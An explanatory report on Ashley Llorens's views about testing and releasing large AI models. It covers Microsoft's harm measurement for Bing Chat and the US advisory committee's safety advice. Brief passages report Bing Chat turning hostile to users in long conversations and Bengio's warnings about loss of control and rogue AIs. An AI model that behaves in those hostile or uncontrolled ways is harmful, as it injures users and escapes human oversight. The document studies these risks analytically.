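# Ashley Llorens on responsible deployment and the societal impact of large AI models

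## Who Llorens is and where his views are recorded

Ashley Llorens is an engineer and research executive who leads Microsoft Research Accelerator. He has worked on artificial intelligence for more than twenty years, first at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and since 2021 at Microsoft. His views on how companies should test and release AI systems matter mainly because of where he works. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's powerful language model GPT-4 months before OpenAI announced it in March 2023, and Llorens's job is to connect Microsoft's researchers with its product teams and with scientists elsewhere. He has also advised the US government as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee.

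### Career and authority

At APL, Llorens founded and directed the Intelligent Systems Center, which worked on machine learning, robotics and neuroscience. His own research concerned autonomous systems under water, on land, in the air and in space, according to his Microsoft Research staff profile, *Ashley Llorens*. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Ashley Llorens*, credits him with the laboratory's first organisation-wide AI strategy. It lists his research interests as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), decisions under uncertainty, human-machine teamwork and "practical AI safety". By 2022 he had also served on advisory boards and studies for the US Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Academy of Sciences, according to MIT Technology Review's *Ashley Llorens*.

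Llorens joined Microsoft as a Distinguished Scientist, a senior technical rank, and at first led the research division's Outreach team. He now works in Accelerator, which invests in programmes and projects meant to turn research ideas into practical results. In Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024), held at a company event that January, he said his team incubates new technologies between research and product groups and runs programmes that link Microsoft's researchers with the wider research community. Microsoft Research's *Evelyne Viegas*, a profile of one of Accelerator's technical advisers, describes how this work begins. Viegas surveys research outside the company, develops a few promising openings into joint projects, and tests them by experiment before they go further.

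Llorens therefore has real influence over programmes, including grants and fellowships for outside researchers, but more limited authority over the laboratories. Microsoft Research's *Lili Cheng* places four of them, in Redmond, New England, New York City and Montreal, under another executive. Microsoft's descriptions of Llorens's post mention no power to approve, delay or stop a product launch. The same division appears in Nyhan's *6 AI trends you’ll see more of in 2025*, a Microsoft post of December 2024, where Sarah Bird, chief product officer of Responsible AI, explains the safety testing of products and Llorens discusses AI in science. When he says "we" about a Microsoft launch, he is speaking as a colleague of the people who decided on it, and there is no reason to assume he was one of them.

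### Four terms

Llorens's remarks depend on a distinction between models and systems, which he drew in the April 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, the podcast he hosted. He described a model as a kind of program that maps inputs to outputs and is created by learning from data. Developers train a *large model*, or foundation model, on very broad data, and people then use it for many tasks; GPT-4 is an example. Such models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the product a company releases, and the model is one component of it.

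*Deployment* means putting an AI system into use by real people. A company can correct some of a model's faults in the system around it. Llorens's guest in that episode, the Microsoft researcher Ece Kamar, gave the example of search, where GPT-4 produced more accurate answers when the system first supplied it with the top search results. Engineers call this technique grounding. A test of the model alone may therefore miss faults and remedies that appear only in the finished product.

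*Responsible AI* is Microsoft's name for its work on finding and reducing the harms of its AI systems. On the January 2024 panel, Llorens treated the term as the company's way of talking about AI safety and applied it to published research as well as products. Ahmed Awadallah, another Microsoft Research panellist, said his team had held back an early version of Orca, a small language model, because the company did not yet have a settled process for releasing it safely.

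*Sociotechnical* describes a technology together with the people and organisations that use it and the society in which they do so. Kamar's discussion of errors in the Microsoft Research episode shows why the term is useful. The harm from the same kind of error depends on how people use the model. An invented fact in a poem may leave no one worse off, but a search engine that gives wrong guidance on a critical health question can injure someone.

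### What each kind of source can show

Much of what Llorens has said in public comes from events that Microsoft organised and transcribed. The clearest evidence of his views comes from talks he gave alone, such as Microsoft Research's *Research Forum Closing Remarks and Announcements* (2024), where he said that foundation models were changing how people do research across the sciences. He was speaking for Microsoft and announcing its programmes, so the talk is good evidence of what he will assert in public but is unlikely to reveal any doubts he has about the company. Interviews with outside journalists are rarer. One is The 21st's *Best of*, a public radio conversation from Illinois about the benefits and risks of smarter machines.

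It takes more care to identify Llorens's views in the podcast *AI Frontiers*, where he interviewed Microsoft colleagues about GPT-4 and its successors from March 2023 to March 2024. His questions often contain claims, but a host may put a view to a guest in order to hear the answer. In the first episode, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), he told the machine learning theorist Sébastien Bubeck that a system which begins to pursue goals needs "serious sandboxing or alignment or other kinds of guardrails". It is fair to treat this as his opinion. Sandboxing means confining a program so that it cannot affect anything outside a test environment, and alignment means making a system's behaviour match what people intend. A little earlier he had asked Bubeck whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was the right goal for the field at all, which shows only that he thought the question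 worth asking. The claims that can most safely be attributed to him are those he repeats on several occasions or marks with a phrase such as "I think".

The guests' answers do not record Llorens's own views. On the Microsoft Research panel that he moderated, Kamar said she personally believed that there could not be "any camps about stopping AI versus going as fast as possible", and that the task was to build AI responsibly. Of the guests' remarks, this is the easiest to misattribute to Llorens, because it sounds like the position of a Microsoft executive who talks about responsible deployment and appears in a transcript that he introduces. But Llorens had only asked the panel how they stayed in touch with views from outside the laboratory. After Kamar answered, he neither endorsed nor disputed her point about camps, and spoke instead about the many disciplines, from law to medicine, that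 now take part in computing research.

Committee documents that name him are weaker evidence of his own views, because they show what the members agreed to sign but seldom who wanted a given sentence or who gave way. Some of Microsoft's posts quote him directly, some paraphrase him, and some carry the company's own promotional text with his name near it. His conversation with the researcher Hanna Wallach about Bing Chat, published as an episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, includes an introduction by the company as well as Llorens's questions and Wallach's answers.

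### The "phase change"

Llorens opened the first *AI Frontiers* episode with the premise of most of his later remarks. He said that GPT-4 and the models after it "represent a phase change in the decades-long pursuit of artificial intelligence". The term comes from physics, where gradual cooling eventually turns water to ice. He was claiming that steady growth in models had similarly produced a difference in kind. Microsoft also used the phrase in its standard description of the series.

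Llorens repeated this idea in different words. In a later Microsoft Research episode, with Awadallah, he called GPT-4 a "watershed moment". He spoke of an inflection point in January 2024 and of a paradigm shift in March 2024, in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024). He explained the shift by saying that AI systems were beginning to show more general intelligence, by which he meant abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving that apply to many tasks, including ones for which no one had explicitly trained them.

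His most specific evidence comes from a question in his old field, underwater robotics, which he described in the Microsoft Research episode with Kamar. The first time he used GPT-4, he asked it how far away he could hear a sound made in the ocean. GPT-4 listed information he had left out, such as the effect of temperature on the speed of sound in water. It also recommended an array of sonar sensors, assumed the missing values and arrived at an answer. Llorens called the reasoning breathtaking and said he knew no one had explicitly trained the model to do this.

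This exchange is suggestive but thin evidence, because it is a single example and Llorens did not say whether the answer was correct. Bubeck had said in the first Microsoft Research episode that he and his colleagues did not know exactly what data GPT-4 had learned from, so its training data may have included many similar textbook problems. Llorens also relied on what he called the "AI moment", the surprise that, in his observation, everyone feels when they first use such a model. That surprise shows that the system exceeded expectations, but not how it works or where it will fail.

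Ida Momennejad, who studies human and machine cognition at Microsoft, supplied the best evidence on the other side as a guest on Llorens's own podcast. In the March 2024 Microsoft Research episode, she described experiments that tested whether language models can plan. She and her colleagues gave the models written descriptions of connected rooms, or of people who pass messages to one another, and asked for a route from one point to another. Then they changed the connections so that the model had to find a detour or a shortcut. They tested eight models and repeated each prompt thirty times at each of three settings of randomness. None of the models coped reliably with the changes. They did much worse on a branching layout of six or seven points than on one of fifteen points in two lines, and all of them, including GPT-4, invented doors that did not exist. In a separate study, GPT-4 solved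 the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods in a fixed order, in at most 10 per cent of attempts, and it never solved the four-disk version.

Llorens did not dispute the results. He asked how hard the same tasks would be for people, and Momennejad answered that people do not do equally well on all of them either, though they can solve the Tower of Hanoi. Llorens had conceded at the start of the conversation that humanity is "not very good at measuring general intelligence, especially in machines". This concession makes his premise, that machines have become more generally intelligent, more defensible but also harder to check, because checking it requires an agreed way to measure general intelligence. The sonar answer and the invented doors both fit the reading that the range of tasks open to one model had widened abruptly, while its reliability on any single task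 had not improved as much.

In 2023, Kamar told Llorens that the field was in the middle of a "phase transition" and had not reached the best possible model or the best way to communicate with one. Llorens did not go that far, but he also seems to have seen the change as unfinished. He included future models in the phase change from the start, and he told Awadallah that progress was still accelerating after GPT-4.

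In the first Microsoft Research episode, Bubeck said GPT-4 could not prove mathematical theorems that humans did not know how to prove. He then imagined a successor, GPT-5, proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, in a form that a computer could verify but no human could understand. This was Bubeck's thought experiment, not a forecast by Llorens.

### His forecast for 2025

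Llorens has made few predictions that anyone can check against a date. He gave one to Yahoo Finance for an article about what 2025 would bring, and Microsoft summarised the article on Microsoft Research's *News & features* page. According to Llorens, models would soon handle far more complex tasks; the examples given were sorting customer requests and tracking employees' expenses. The summary also includes a forecast of better energy efficiency. Because this is Microsoft's paraphrase of a journalist's article, it is a fair guide to what he forecast but not to his exact words or how confident he was.

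The forecast about tasks now looks cautious. By late 2026, models work as agents, carrying out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes sorting customer requests look modest. Llorens was right about the direction, but the examples, if they are his, were much less ambitious than what followed.

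Energy is harder to judge, because efficiency and total consumption can rise together. Nyhan reported that the work done by the world's data centres grew about ninefold between 2010 and 2020, while their electricity demand rose by only 10 per cent. Those figures predate the wide use of large models, so they don't show what has happened since. The efficiency theme in that post came from Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, not from Llorens. Microsoft still treated the question as open in April 2026, when a Microsoft Research podcast with Doug Burger and two colleagues examined data centres' worldwide emissions alongside gains in efficiency.

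On science, Nyhan quoted Llorens as predicting that in 2025 AI tools would begin to have a "measurable impact on the throughput of the people and institutions" working on problems such as sustainable materials and new drugs. Throughput here means how much research they complete in a given time. Llorens gave no figure or method of measurement, so the prediction is difficult to disprove.

After December 2024 his public statements become sparse. In March 2025 he gave opening remarks at a Microsoft Research meeting on nuclear fusion. *1st Annual Fusion Summit* (Llorens, Takeda and colleagues, 2025) presented the meeting as an inquiry into how AI might speed up fusion research, a subject closer to his forecast about science than to the safety of deployed products. His substantive remarks on testing and releasing large models date mostly from 2023 and early 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading example.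 They are not evidence of his views on the far more autonomous systems of late 2026.

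## Measuring harm before and after release: Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, its first major product to use GPT-4, as part of its search engine in February 2023. On 28 September that year, Llorens devoted an episode of *AI Frontiers* to how the company had prepared the chatbot. His guest, Hanna Wallach, manages researchers at Microsoft Research in New York City and had led the research on harmful content for the launch. The episode contains Llorens's clearest statements about testing a product for harm, though Wallach supplied nearly all the detail.

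### What Llorens claimed

In the transcript that Microsoft Research published, Llorens opened by asking how to make a chat system safe for a child, a question he and Wallach did not return to. He said that a system's ability to talk coherently about almost anything makes it both compelling and hard to make safe. *Red teaming*, in which people deliberately look for faults and harmful behaviour in a system, had become more important over the previous year. But Llorens thought Microsoft needed to know not only which harms are possible but also their *prevalence* (how often they occur across a system's use) and *severity* (how bad they are when they occur).

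He also said that testing models on static datasets had become "the de facto way to measure progress in AI". These datasets, called *static benchmarks*, are fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to score and compare models. Llorens contrasted this testing with the "more dynamic approach" that Microsoft takes with products, and asked Wallach how useful she had found benchmarks.

His remaining claim is less certain, because he put it as a question. He asked how a researcher should reason about tensions between the norms a society holds collectively and the preferences of one user in one conversation. The question matters for his own position because he had just described safe systems as ones that match "societal norms and values". By that standard, a chatbot can give its user exactly what the user wants and still be unsafe.

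### How Wallach's team measured harm

Wallach learned about GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics, ran a quick evaluation of an early version. The evaluators found it more fluent than GPT-3 and better at reasoning, but the risks they knew from GPT-3 remained or had grown, and there were new ones. The risks included stereotyping, invented facts and highly persuasive language. A couple of months later Microsoft asked Wallach to lead the research on harmful content for Bing Chat, with only months left before the launch. Her team had already spent eight months on a framework for measuring unfair treatment of social groups, and now had to extend it to open-ended conversation and other kinds of harmful content.

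Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard prescribes three stages: identify, measure and mitigate. Identifying a harm means finding individual cases of it, through red teaming or, after release, through users' complaints. Measurement shows how widespread the problem is. Mitigation reduces it, and measuring again shows whether the fix worked. Wallach said that going straight from identification to mitigation "doesn't cut it", because a few examples reveal little about how widespread a problem is.

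Wallach explained that harms such as stereotyping are difficult to measure because they are social phenomena, which no one can measure directly. Her team first defined the harms and wrote inputs for the system, then ran the inputs to generate outputs, and finally evaluated the outputs. She compared this process to giving the AI system a survey.

The team generated the inputs from templates based on taxonomies of harm in the social sciences and linguistics. One template was a question about how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person was wrong, with blanks for the sister, the person and the objection. Putting "gay" and "woman" in two of the blanks tested whether Bing Chat would stigmatise people for their sexuality, while using an ethnic group and a reference to terrorism tested for an ethnic stereotype. The team could produce many questions from a few templates and use the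 taxonomies to see which types of harm they covered.

The same taxonomies shaped the guidelines that human experts used to judge Bing Chat's answers. To repeat its measurements at scale, the team rewrote these guidelines for GPT-4 and revised them until the model's judgments matched the experts' to an acceptable degree. Wallach gave no figure for the agreement.

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI Applications* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023), which Wallach co-authored, described a closely related method the following month. The paper does not name Bing Chat, but one of its sample scripts has a user search the web with a chatbot. One language model plays the user, following instructions from experts, and talks to the system under test. GPT-4 then grades the conversation. The experts might have violent content rated from 1 to 10, for instance,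 and count anything at 7 or above as a defect. The defect rate is the share of conversations that are defective. It reflects severity only crudely, since a conversation rated 7 counts as much as one rated 10.

To check GPT-4 as a grader, the team had people and the model score the same 266 answers from 1 to 5 for how well they kept to a source text. The scores matched exactly in 60 per cent of cases and came within one point in 80.5 per cent, which is a loose fit on a five-point scale. The paper has no figure for how often two people agree, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from GPT-4. The model sometimes graded the same answer differently on a second run, and it sometimes justified a grade by citing text that was not there. Magooda and colleagues made the grades more consistent by taking the majority result of several runs. They also warned that the measured amount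 of harmful content should be treated as a lower bound.

### Why existing benchmarks did not serve

Wallach's team looked for existing tests before building its own. Many did not clearly define what they measured, and some combined distinct problems under a general heading such as "bias" or "toxicity". They also took little account of the product in which a sentence might appear. Wallach said a chatbot is allowed to describe violence when recapping a film's plot, but not to threaten violence. A user may talk about being stereotyped, but a chatbot should not pretend it has been stereotyped. Adapting the tests to Bing Chat was often no easier than building new ones.

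A company also uses the results differently from a researcher, who can run a benchmark once and publish the number. Microsoft needed to repeat its measurements to compare possible fixes before release and to notice changes afterwards, and people with different jobs across the company had to be able to interpret them. This supports Llorens's contrast between benchmarks and product testing, though the evidence is one team's experience, mostly with tests of fairness. It does not show that benchmarks fail to track the general progress of AI, which was the task he mentioned. The neglect of context extends beyond Microsoft, however. The National AI Advisory Committee found that few evaluations look at societal impact.

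### Product policy and the decision to release

Wallach gave what she called a practical but unsatisfying answer to the conflict between social norms and users' preferences. Developers should write down what their product may and may not do, make it follow that policy, and treat the policy as a starting point for discussion with users. She admitted that this was "kind of skirting the question". Under this approach, the company makes the initial decision, but whose norms it should adopt remains an open question. Llorens did not press her, and returned to the three-stage approach.

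The mitigations she described included filters on training data, inputs and outputs; standing instructions that the system adds to each user's message; and further training on human preferences. People can circumvent such mitigations, so most products combine several. If they are still not enough, she said, there is always "the option to delay deployment or even to decide not to deploy".

This was the most consequential remark in the conversation, but Llorens moved on to another subject. Neither of them said what result would be bad enough to stop a release, or who would make the decision. Ray reported in *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, a September 2024 Microsoft article, that measurements from Wallach's team help the company's leaders decide if and when a system is ready. The article mentions no threshold, and Microsoft has not described any result that would bind those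 leaders.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how prevalence and severity work together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations and sees harm A in 40 of them and harm B in two. At those rates, a million conversations would produce about 4,000 cases of A and 200 of B. If the company judges one case of B to be 30 times as bad as one case of A, the 200 cases of B are as bad as 6,000 cases of A. That is more than the 4,000 cases of A expected, so the company should deal with B first.

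A red team working alone might have found one example of each harm. The company would then have known that both were possible, but not that harm A was 20 times as common as the other, and it could not have checked whether a fix had halved the rate of either.

The ranking is uncertain, though. B outranks A only if it occurs more than about 133 times per million, and with only two cases seen, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for rare events runs from about 24 to 720 per million. Ten times as much testing, with 20 cases of B, would narrow the interval to roughly 120 to 310, which still includes 133. Rare harms are the hardest to count, and they may be the ones that matter most.

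The figure of 30 is a value judgement. Someone who thought B was only ten times as bad would give it a weight of 2,000 and put A first, and testing could not prove them wrong. Experts also make value judgements earlier, when they decide what counts as a case of either harm.

Extrapolating from 10,000 conversations to a million works only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Microsoft's do not, because its templates deliberately steer conversations towards harmful subjects. Magooda and colleagues say that their defect rates can be used to compare two systems, or the same system before and after a fix, but not to estimate the absolute likelihood of harm. A rate of zero means only that the system failed none of the tests in the set. Llorens had asked how prevalent harms might be across a range of possible interactions, but the published method cannot measure how often users will encounter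 them.

### The launch

Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023 as a preview for a limited group of users. Within days, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published an account of a conversation with it that lasted more than two hours. According to Mollman (2023), the conversation left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". Roose conceded in the column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, that most people would probably use Bing for simpler things such as homework and shopping.

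In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft explained that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". People were also using the chatbot for social entertainment, which Microsoft "didn't fully envision".

Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports that the chatbot launched with no limits. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft said in the announcement that most users found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It then relaxed the limits in steps.

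Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, overstated the difficulty when he told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Testers can run long conversations, and they can use simulated users to continue well past 15 questions. Fortune (2023) also reported a warning from outside the lab. Months earlier, a previous version had apparently told a user in India, "You are alone and powerless". In Wallach's terms, this was a signal for the identification stage, and the later stages depend on someone noticing such signals.

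Scott was right, more narrowly, that Microsoft had not foreseen how people would want to use the product. A team that expects short searches will mostly test those, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the hostile replies tended to appear late in a conversation. Very long conversations were a small share of the total, but even 1 per cent of a million conversations is 10,000.

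Wallach's measurements may have been accurate. Microsoft has not published the results from before the launch, and her examples were of stereotyping, demeaning language and violence, not of a chatbot that becomes hostile to its user. But the launch shows that carefully measuring a list of harms offers little protection against harms that arise from an unexpected use. After release, Microsoft followed something close to its three stages. It gathered user reports and data on session length, imposed a cap, and then gradually changed the cap. By then, however, the public had identified some of the harms. In September Llorens asked Wallach how the early days of the project had felt, but not whether her team's measurements had given any warning of the conversations in February, which neither of them mentioned.

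### Evaluation as social science

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turned the lessons of such projects into a general argument. They argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have faced for decades with concepts such as democracy and ideology. Their framework, adapted from one in political science, has four levels. The *background concept* is the broad and often disputed idea, such as text that demeans a social group. The *systematized concept* defines that idea explicitly through things an observer can detect, such as sentences that equate a group with animals or a disease. *Measurement instruments*, such as guidelines for graders, put the definition into practice. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

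In their view, AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third, writing a test for "stereotyping" or "mathematical reasoning" without defining the term, so no one can be sure what the score represents. Separating the levels also lets people without technical training argue about the definition. In one example from the team's own work, the original definition of demeaning text did not cover calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

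The paper lists seven ways to question whether a measurement is valid. Some are technical, such as checking that a score for demeaning text doesn't just measure negative tone. Another is to consider the effects of acting on the measurement. If a company suppresses everything that scores as demeaning, it may also suppress answers to people who ask for advice about prejudice they have suffered.

An appendix discusses the problem that Bing Chat had exposed. Before release, there is no ordinary use to sample. Testers cannot simply replay what people typed into an older chatbot, because each message depends on the reply before it, and a new system would have replied differently. They can simulate users, but they must show that the simulated users behave like real ones, and Wallach and colleagues offer no general way to do this.

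They answer several objections. One is that current tests are flawed but "kind of work", and they reply that this is no longer good enough for systems in wide use. Another is that changing the field's habits will take a lot of work. They answer "Correct", and add that any improvement would. They also concede that better measurements do not by themselves lead to better decisions, which applies directly to a company that keeps its release criteria private. The objection about the work involved seems stronger than the one about current tests, since a company with a few months before a launch may not have time to consult every group its definitions affect.

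### Llorens on evaluation elsewhere

Before he spoke to Wallach, Llorens asked Ece Kamar in the April 2023 Microsoft Research episode how anyone tests a general-purpose system. She replied that the traditional method of holding back part of the data as a test set was no longer suitable. Her colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate conversations from common search queries and check them for invented facts, while people reviewed the results and concentrated on the most critical cases. Wallach later described a similar method. Kamar said that the field was still in the "early days" of working out what evaluation should look like.

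On the Microsoft Research panel of January 2024, Llorens said he thinks a lot about evaluation. He contrasted benchmarks that try to test a model's general intelligence with "end-to-end evaluation in the context of use", and asked how much researchers consider the latter. He had drawn the same contrast with Wallach, so it is fair to treat it as a settled view. Kamar answered that the field needs both, because tests of a model and tests of a whole system measure different things.

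Two months later, Ida Momennejad described to Llorens an experiment that shows how much a model's performance can depend on the system around it. After GPT-4 did poorly on the Tower of Hanoi, she explained in the Microsoft Research episode, her team had the model play several roles, with one proposing moves, another predicting their results and another checking for errors. The success rate on the three-disk puzzle rose to about 70 per cent and the impossible moves disappeared, although the system sometimes needed 20 or more rounds to reach an answer. The model was the same throughout, so its score alone would have badly underestimated what a product built around it could do. This matters for safety because a surrounding system can add dangerous abilities as well as remove errors.

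On the January panel, Llorens said that evaluation and safety would become "even more complicated" as models handled images as well as text and began to act in the world as agents. He did not suggest how to measure the harm such systems might do. The tests Wallach described grade what a chatbot writes, so they could miss the harm done by an agent that deletes a file or sends a payment to the wrong person without writing anything offensive.

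## Advice to the US government on AI safety

In May 2024, eight months after the Bing Chat episode, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) gave the US government advice on AI safety that Llorens had helped to prepare. The advice dealt with problems he had raised with Wallach, such as how much a test of the model alone can reveal. It also dealt with the risk that AI might cause a catastrophe, a subject on which he has said very little in public.

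### A committee that can only advise

Congress provided for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the committee first met in May 2022. It advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office in the White House. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, administers the committee, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. Members can serve up to two three-year terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024).

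The 23 members in May 2024 included executives at Google, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM, a co-founder of Anthropic, several professors, and a director from the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. Llorens, a Microsoft vice president, was one of several members whose employers sold the kind of system under discussion.

NAIAC can question experts in public and recommend what the government should do. It cannot make rules, fund its own proposals or require an agency to act on them. When it delivered its first report in 2023, the deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, promised only to consider the recommendations. Some NAIAC documents make no recommendations. In an archived list of its work, NAIAC (2025) separates recommendations from "non-decisional documents", which include findings.

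### The May 2024 document

NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) drew on evidence from fifteen experts the committee had invited to two panels that March. It lists six members of the committee's working group on safety, trust and rights as contributors, including Llorens. A quorum of the full committee approved the text.

His name on that list shows that he took part in the work, but not which sentences he supported. The parts on evaluation probably reflect his opinion, because they match what he said on the Microsoft panel two months before the hearing. He has not, on his own, expressed a similar judgement to the document's on catastrophic risk.

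The committee started from the view that safety depends on the setting as well as the model. A system can cause harm through a technical error, as when a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian with darker skin. It can also cause harm while working as designed, as when a criminal uses a language model to write phishing emails. Users may trust a system too much to notice its mistakes. NAIAC pointed to the collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as cases of organisational as well as technical failure. It therefore counted a wide range of problems as AI safety issues, from biased decisions by simple systems to the use of AI in making biological or nuclear weapons.

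NAIAC also found that the science of measuring AI's effects is young. It cited a Georgetown University count in which safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. Even red teaming had no agreed best practice and no standard for reporting results. Researchers had studied alignment extensively but found it hard to measure. The committee described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative".

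NAIAC concluded that technical tests alone are probably insufficient. Red teaming can expose a model's weaknesses, but it reveals little about what happens when, for instance, a busy hospital starts to rely on the model. NAIAC therefore also wanted *sociotechnical evaluation*, which looks at how people use a system and how it affects them. Its examples included tests with human participants, reviews of a developer's safety practices, staged releases, and impact studies before and after launch. Citing the journalist Julia Angwin, NAIAC added that there was little evidence of companies testing for societal safety, though a footnote pointed to a differing statement from Angela Jiang of OpenAI.

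NAIAC urged the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had launched in November 2023, to write rigorous standards covering near-term and long-term risks, simple and advanced systems, and technical and social failures. It also urged the federal government to use existing methods, such as impact assessments, and to provide "substantial funding" for better ones, especially sociotechnical methods.

The advice is sensible but too broad to give much guidance. NAIAC did not specify an amount of funding or help the institute decide which risks to study first, although a new body cannot study them all at once. It refused to choose because it thought that focusing too much on any one kind of risk would give an incomplete view of safety.

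### Where the 86 per cent comes from

To support its case for sociotechnical evaluation, NAIAC wrote that 86 per cent of all evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) focus on what the system can do. The figure comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a review by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind. William Isaac co-wrote the review and was also one of the committee's fifteen experts, so the review and the expert statement in NAIAC's footnote are not independent of each other.

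The review sorted evaluations into three layers, using misinformation as an example. A *capability* test checks whether a model produces false statements. A *human interaction* test checks whether those statements mislead the model's users. A *systemic impact* test looks for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the media. The team collected every relevant evaluation that its authors and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, kept those with published results from a generative system, and assigned each to a layer. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6 per cent tested capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact.

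NAIAC's wording overstated this result. The review covered only evaluations of social and ethical risks, and Weidinger and colleagues did not assume that they had found them all. They counted published evaluations, so a test that companies run every day had the same weight as one run once. Some of the 86 per cent also address social harm. Weidinger and colleagues placed tests for stereotypes in a model's output in the capability layer, whereas NAIAC gave evaluations of bias as an example of sociotechnical testing.

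By the same rule, most of Microsoft's pre-release measurement of Bing Chat would count as capability testing, because the human interaction layer requires human participants. Llorens had contrasted this approach with static benchmarks, but it was still mainly a study of the system's output. The data Microsoft gathered on real sessions after launch came closer to what NAIAC was asking for.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to an update from the same team. They searched academic databases and the websites of policy organisations instead of relying mainly on what they already knew. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations published up to 15 December 2023 and again found few that dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. The well-covered subjects also had gaps. Of 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content,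 23 per cent measured bias through links between gender and occupation, while few looked at traits such as age, disability or religion.

Studies of later systems count different things. Jafari Meimandi (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers on AI agents from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 83 per cent included technical measures, 30 per cent included human-centred measures, and only 15 per cent included both. Because these categories overlap, the 83 per cent is not an update of the earlier figure of 86.

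In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models, rating the detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. That gap is probably exaggerated, because the team searched for outside studies on these subjects, while a developer who left one out scored zero. It is more telling that developers' reports covered bias and environmental costs less over time. One interviewee said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate.

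In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used 1,178 papers about safety and reliability to study five companies, including Microsoft. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on the stage before deployment. The imbalance NAIAC described has therefore probably lasted, though the 86 per cent figure does not measure its present size.

### Existential risk and Bengio's case

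NAIAC addressed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, in October 2023. In its two-sentence *Statement* (2023), NAIAC held that arguments about this risk should not detract from work on existing risks or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society". Llorens sat on the committee, but the statement names no contributors, so it cannot be treated as his view.

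The committee did not deny that the risk was real, but it was concerned that the risk would draw attention away from present problems. It did not also warn against letting present problems crowd out preparation for later ones. The May 2024 document was more balanced because it asked the AI Safety Institute to cover both.

Two months before the statement, the committee received the opposing case from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) accepted that AI could bring vast benefits, but only if people identified and reduced its risks. He expected misuse to threaten democracy and national security within one to three years, and thought loss of control, with existential risk, might follow "in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty".

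Bengio wanted governments to start immediately on national regulation that could adapt quickly, and on talks with China about shared principles for monitoring AI. Other countries would join later, because computer and biological viruses can spread across borders. He also proposed large public investment in open safety research, along with classified research on defences against "rogue AIs". Non-profit laboratories in several democracies would do the classified work, so that it could continue if democracy weakened in one country.

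Bengio and the committee agreed on more than the October statement suggests. Both listed bias and discrimination among the risks to address, but they differed over how much a government should do now about a danger that is uncertain and perhaps years away.

NAIAC's *Findings* (2023) reported on the hearing for which Bengio had written, and was the closest the committee came to a reply. It included his division of research into open and classified work, citing his testimony to the US Senate. It also listed adaptive regulation and cooperation with countries beyond America's traditional allies, though it did not name China. The committee noted that experts disagreed about the type, timing and likelihood of existential risk. It added that long-term risks were by definition more uncertain because they are not present in society today.

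Bengio had admitted the uncertainty and wanted governments to prepare anyway, so this does not answer him. If defences take years to build, a government that waits for firm evidence may start too late. The committee's position is stronger as advice about what regulators can do now, because they can already test a lending system for bias but have no agreed way to measure how close a system is to escaping control.

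### Was the evidence "largely speculative"?

NAIAC based this judgement on statements from two of its fifteen experts, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, and did not cite Bengio's submission. The judgement is still right in one sense, since no AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind Bengio feared, but there is now more evidence about what might lead to one.

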